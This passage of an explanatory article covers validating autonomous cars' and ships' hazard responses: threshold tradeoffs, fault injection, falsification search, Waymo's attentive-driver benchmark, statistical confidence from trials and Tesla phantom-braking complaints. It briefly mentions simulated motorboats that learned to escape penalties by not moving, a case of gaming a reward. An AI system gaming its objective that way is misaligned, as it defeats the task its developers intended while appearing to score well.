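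| False alarms | Hazards missed, present sensor | Hazards missed, better sensor | Total harm, present sensor | Total harm, better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 730c | 510c |
| 31% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 980c | 370c |
| 16% | 16% | 2.3% | 1,750c | 390c |
| 6.7% | 31% | 6.7% | 3,150c | 730c |
| 2.3% | 50% | 16% | 5,020c | 1,610c |

Changing a system's threshold reduces either missed hazards or needless stops but increases the other, while a better sensor can reduce both. When each sensor's threshold is set so that it misses 2.3% of hazards, the present sensor responds to half of the spurious returns and the better one to only 16%. A test that reports only misses would give the two the same score, although the present sensor causes about three times as many needless stops.

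The best threshold depends on the curve, how common real hazards are, and how much harm each type of error does. In this example, the best setting is 50% for the present sensor and 31% for the better one. A developer who installed the better sensor but kept the old rate of false alarms would lose part of the improvement.

The number of collisions avoided is an even worse measure on its own, because a car that never moves avoids all of them. The motorboats learned to escape penalties in the same way, by not moving. CARNOVEL counts a trip as successful only if the car arrives, so a car that stays still fails the test.

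The threshold can also be in the planner. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a planner that assumes another driver will cut in, or will stay out, once the probability of either exceeds 0.95, and otherwise keeps both possibilities open. They call the number illustrative and note that any response based on it depends on calibration. A tester could vary the threshold in the same way, using pairs of scenes in which a car drifts towards the lane line and then either crosses it or drifts back.

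### Injecting faults

In fault injection, a tester takes a simulated scene that the controller handles correctly and reruns it with corrupted data. The tester may add noise to positions, delete a pedestrian from the object list for half a second, freeze a camera image or insert an object that does not exist. Inserting an object tests the harmless case, in which the data show a hazard that isn't there. The tester can also increase the fault gradually to find out how much error the controller tolerates and whether it becomes more cautious as the fault grows.

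The timing of the faults matters as much as their number. Suppose a detector produces ten frames a second and the program deletes a pedestrian from 20% of them at random. She will be missing from all five frames in a given run only about 3 times in 10,000, and a tracker can easily bridge the shorter gaps. If the program deletes the same 20% as one full second in every five, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres without seeing her. Random deletion at 20% would almost never reproduce a real error as long as the one in the recorded scene described earlier, where perception missed the car ahead for 38 frames.

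Testers can also distort a model's predicted uncertainty, as Shah and colleagues did by scaling it up and down. With HAICU, the better of their two prediction models, cutting the uncertainty to a third or a quarter raised the driving score slightly, but halving it did not. With Trajectron++, the score was 0.56 at the original setting, 0.58 at each of the three reductions, and between 0.43 and 0.52 when they increased the uncertainty. The time to collision varied without a trend.

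Shah and colleagues attribute this erratic behaviour to poor calibration at the outset, although Trajectron++ scored no worse than HAICU on their general measure of calibration in the same traffic. Whatever the cause, the same corruption affected one planner differently depending on which predictor supplied its forecasts. A fault-injection result therefore applies to the combination tested, and developers have to repeat the test when they replace a part.

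### Searching for broken rules at sea

A tester who tries 20 values each for the other ship's bearing, course and speed needs 8,000 simulations. Adding 20 values each for wind, current and visibility raises the total to 64 million, which would take about two years at one second each. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* describes one way to reduce the work. The method draws encounters from Sobol sequences, which spread points evenly over the possible combinations, then uses fixed rules to pick out the hazardous ones.

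Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, choose each encounter in the light of the earlier results. They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which applies temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance. Each simulation then gets a robustness score, which is positive if the ship met the requirement and negative if it did not. For a rule that the ship must always stay at least 200 metres from others, the score is

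minimum over time of (distance − 200).

A ship whose closest approach is 260 metres scores +60, and one whose closest approach is 180 metres scores −20. The score therefore distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, which helps a search program move towards a failure.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measured points, then predicts each untested encounter's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program prioritises encounters with low predicted scores or high uncertainty. Suppose the predicted score is +50 for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 10, and +90 for another, with a standard deviation of 60. Two standard deviations below the prediction, the first scores +30 and the second −30. A cautious program would simulate the second one next, even though its predicted score is higher. This resembles the doubt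 rule, because an encounter counts as a possible failure until the program has enough information about it.

The search ends when it finds a violation or has covered the whole range of encounters to a chosen level of confidence. Torben and colleagues applied it to a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They report that it completed the verification in feasible time and found failures that would be difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

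Their requirements covered safe distance, compliance with the COLREGs and completion of the mission. The mission requirement penalises a ship that never moves. If the vessel must at some point come within 50 metres of its destination, its score is 50 minus the closest distance it reaches, in metres. A vessel that stays at a quay 2,000 metres away scores −1,950, however safe it is there.

The program's reported confidence assumes that similar encounters get similar scores, which may not hold for a controller with sharp internal boundaries. Under Waltz and Okhrin's reward, for example, a ship 4° off the bow and 8° from the reverse course falls into no category. If such a gap caused a failure in a narrow band of angles, a smooth statistical model fitted to encounters on either side could miss it. Testers who know where a controller's categories begin and end should add cases on both sides of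 each boundary.

Later work accounts for measurement and prediction errors in the score. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a monitor that calculates bounds on robustness, allowing for errors in its model of how ships move. If the bounds run from −10 to +130, the ship may be breaking the rule, and a conservative monitor would assume that it is. Researchers also tested an automatic docking system in the testbed's basin, which has scale-model vessels.

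Glomsrud et al. (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, argue that simulation needs to be combined with formal evidence. In contract-based design, each component comes with a guarantee that holds as long as stated assumptions do. A tracker's contract might guarantee positions accurate to 20 metres if visibility is at least a kilometre. Testers would then know to look for failures when visibility is just above or just below a kilometre.

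### Waymo's attentive driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a simulated collision does not by itself show that a car performed badly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict, a level of attention no real driver always maintains. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the driver model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

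The model's response time comes from recordings of human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds. The program tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever gives the best result. A human driver would have to choose without knowing the results. Waymo sets a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the driving software has to meet a stricter standard in those cases.

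The test library for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo's engineers recorded many of the scenarios on a closed track, adjusted the positions or speeds of other road users to make the conflict more urgent, and ran the software on the recorded sensor data. They generated others, such as high-speed scenarios, entirely by computer. For dense city streets, they added people stepping out of a crowd, scooter riders leaving a crosswalk and a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

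The software passed the test, which required it to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model driver in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and overall for both vehicles and vulnerable road users. Because each group was judged separately, good results with cars could not offset bad results with cyclists. An event counted as serious if the estimated probability of a serious injury reached 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians and for riders.

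This is a demanding test of missed and late responses, but it provides little evidence about false alarms because every scenario contains a real conflict. The collision count also excludes impacts to the rear of the car and any impact while it is stationary. Kusano and colleagues note that an evasive stop might cause a collision with somebody who was not part of the original conflict, but their method does not cover this. Waymo looks for other problems by running new software on large amounts of recorded ordinary driving, which could reveal needless stops.

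Simulated collisions can increase when a car becomes more careful, so engineers then have to look at the manoeuvres themselves. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more conservative and accepted it, since the group still met the criteria. That decision may well have been right.

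The earlier braking also changed when the model driver began its own evasive manoeuvre, so the model apparently starts from the situation the car's approach created. If so, the test does little to reward slowing down before a hazard appears. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision had the same limitation.

### Hazards without a fault, and the UN's scenarios

Nothing had broken in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe; its sensors detected her and its software ran as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it identify the limits of a design, the conditions that can make those limits dangerous, such as low sun or an unusual object, and the ways people may foreseeably misuse the system.

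The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should test known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Kusano and colleagues use the attentive-driver test mainly for known hazardous scenarios. A companion standard, ISO 34502, offers two kinds of pass criteria: a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour per hour and a comparison with a competent, careful driver. Waymo combines elements of both, because an acceptable average can hide a bad result in a single situation.

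UN Regulation 157, which applies to automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, sets out some required responses in numbers. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision as long as the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters its lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. That is the distance needed to lose 10 m/s at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

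The last condition allows the system a short period of uncertainty about whether the vehicle is changing lanes. But a car that braked whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifted within its own lane would also meet this requirement, so testers also need a scenario in which the neighbour drifts but stays in its lane. For automated driving more generally, UN guidelines still being developed in 2022 proposed scenario-based tests as part of certification. At sea, the MASS Code leaves the choice of scenarios largely to each ship's approval process.

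### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a controller passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A tester who runs 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a limit of about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

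A 1% limit on both missed hazards and false alarms allows many more false alarms, because harmless ambiguous objects are far more common than real hazards. If a car encounters 1,000 such objects a day, a false-alarm rate just under 1% could mean nearly ten needless stops a day. Testers may therefore need more trials without a hazard than with one.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 consist of 30 small variations on each of 10 scenes, and the controller either handles all the variations of a scene or fails them all. Then there are effectively 10 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Running the same simulation again adds almost no evidence that the software is safe. When Waymo repeated its full evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores usually changed by no more than 1.5%, which shows only that the simulator is consistent.

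The limit also applies only to the kinds of scenario the tester sampled. Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which its car had to respond to somebody else's action. They came from road tests in which the safety driver had taken over. The scenario library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios.

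If a test omitted a quarter of real conflicts, a 1% limit on the failure rate in the rest would allow an overall failure rate of up to 26%. That figure assumes the car fails in every omitted conflict, which is extreme, and the 419 events were not a random sample of traffic. But more trials with the old library would not have reduced this part of the uncertainty.

A search for failures cannot provide a failure rate for ordinary traffic, because it targets difficult encounters. If a program finds 5 violations in 200 simulated encounters, that 2.5% is not the rate in ordinary traffic. To estimate that rate, testers would have to weight each encounter by how often it occurs. Waymo's scenarios have no such weights, and Kusano and colleagues do not use the scenarios to predict how often the cars will crash.

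Once developers have used a failure to improve the software, passing the same case shows that they fixed it but gives little evidence about new cases. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) makes the search for failures part of training a ship's controller, so the finished controller needs to be tested on new encounters. Kusano and colleagues nevertheless keep a core set of scenarios fixed so that they can compare one release with the next. Developers need a fixed set to detect lost abilities and an unseen set to estimate how the system will perform in other situations.

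### Needless braking in Teslas

False alarms in service are also publicly documented. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers on highways reported that the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph with no vehicle in front. This happened while they were using Tesla's driver-assistance features, including adaptive cruise control, and was unrelated to automatic emergency braking.

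NHTSA had about 300 complaints when it opened its 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles. Tesla released software updates early that year, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. The cars generally stayed in their lanes and the slowdowns created no significant risk of rear-end collisions, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026).

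A calculation supports the agency's view of the hazard. Suppose a car slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s), and the driver behind brakes identically 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 6.7 × 1.5 = 10 metres, however hard both cars brake. At 70 mph, a following distance of one second is 31 metres, which leaves 21 metres. Only a driver less than a third of a second behind would hit the car. A needless full stop from 70 mph would shrink the gap by 47 metres, so the danger of a false alarm depends heavily on how much speed the car loses.

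The complaints are much weaker evidence about how often the cars braked needlessly. Three hundred complaints amount to one for every 2,300 cars, but a car may brake needlessly many times before its owner writes to the regulator, and most owners may never write. Complaints rose after Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, which could reflect worse perception. They also rose after the announcement of a recall over phantom braking that year, but that increase may be partly due to publicity. The later fall may be partly due to owners getting used to the problem or selling their cars.

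The published figures also cover only complaints about needless braking, and a missed hazard may not lead to one. An update can reduce needless braking by improving perception or by raising the threshold for braking, but a higher threshold makes the car miss more real hazards. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to run the software from before and after the update on the same recordings, some with a real obstacle and some without.

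### Does simulated doubt resemble real doubt?

All the simulated tests assume that artificial uncertainty affects a controller roughly the way glare, rain or a half-hidden pedestrian does. Waymo has some evidence for this. Before each new driverless launch, its engineers stage about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track, with the same software and with soft mannequins for pedestrians and cyclists. They require at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions.

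The simulator also reproduces delays in the car's computer. It gives each software module a processing time that the real car exceeds only 5% of the time. Many scenarios use recorded sensor data, which includes real noise. But the track comparison covers only targets soft enough to hit, and agreement on collisions does not show that the software was uncertain about the same things at the same moments. Waymo repeated the whole evaluation with simulated light fog, and that test depends on how well the simulation matches real fog's effect on the sensors. The test does not cover sensor failures, which the company tests by other methods.

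Research simulators are often much less realistic. In Vekinis and Perantonis' ocean simulator, bad weather affects the camera but not the radar, and every detected vessel has an exact position. Tests there include undetected vessels but hardly any position errors. A controller could pass all of them and still respond badly to a radar echo that shifts by 50 metres between sweeps.

Even recordings from real traffic can favour one method over another. On the recordings that Shah and colleagues used for training, HAICU predicted positions eight seconds ahead with an average error of 5.0 metres, about the same as the 5.2 metres from simply assuming that everybody keeps their speed and direction. On nuPlan, the average error was 5.7 metres for HAICU and 3.9 metres for the simple assumption. Shah and colleagues infer that road users in nuPlan more often move at a constant speed. A test set with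 so much steady traffic contains fewer of the hard-to-predict moments in which a conservative default matters.

Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks to bring formal guarantees closer to practical validation. Such a benchmark could use recorded driving, where later frames often resolve real uncertainty in earlier ones. An object that gives a weak sensor return at 80 metres may be identifiable at 30 metres as a plastic bag or a cyclist. Testers can use the later frames to label the earlier ones, show the software only the earlier ones, and count how often it is too cautious or not cautious enough. The method works best for the software's first response, because once the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the later frames no longer show what it would have seen.
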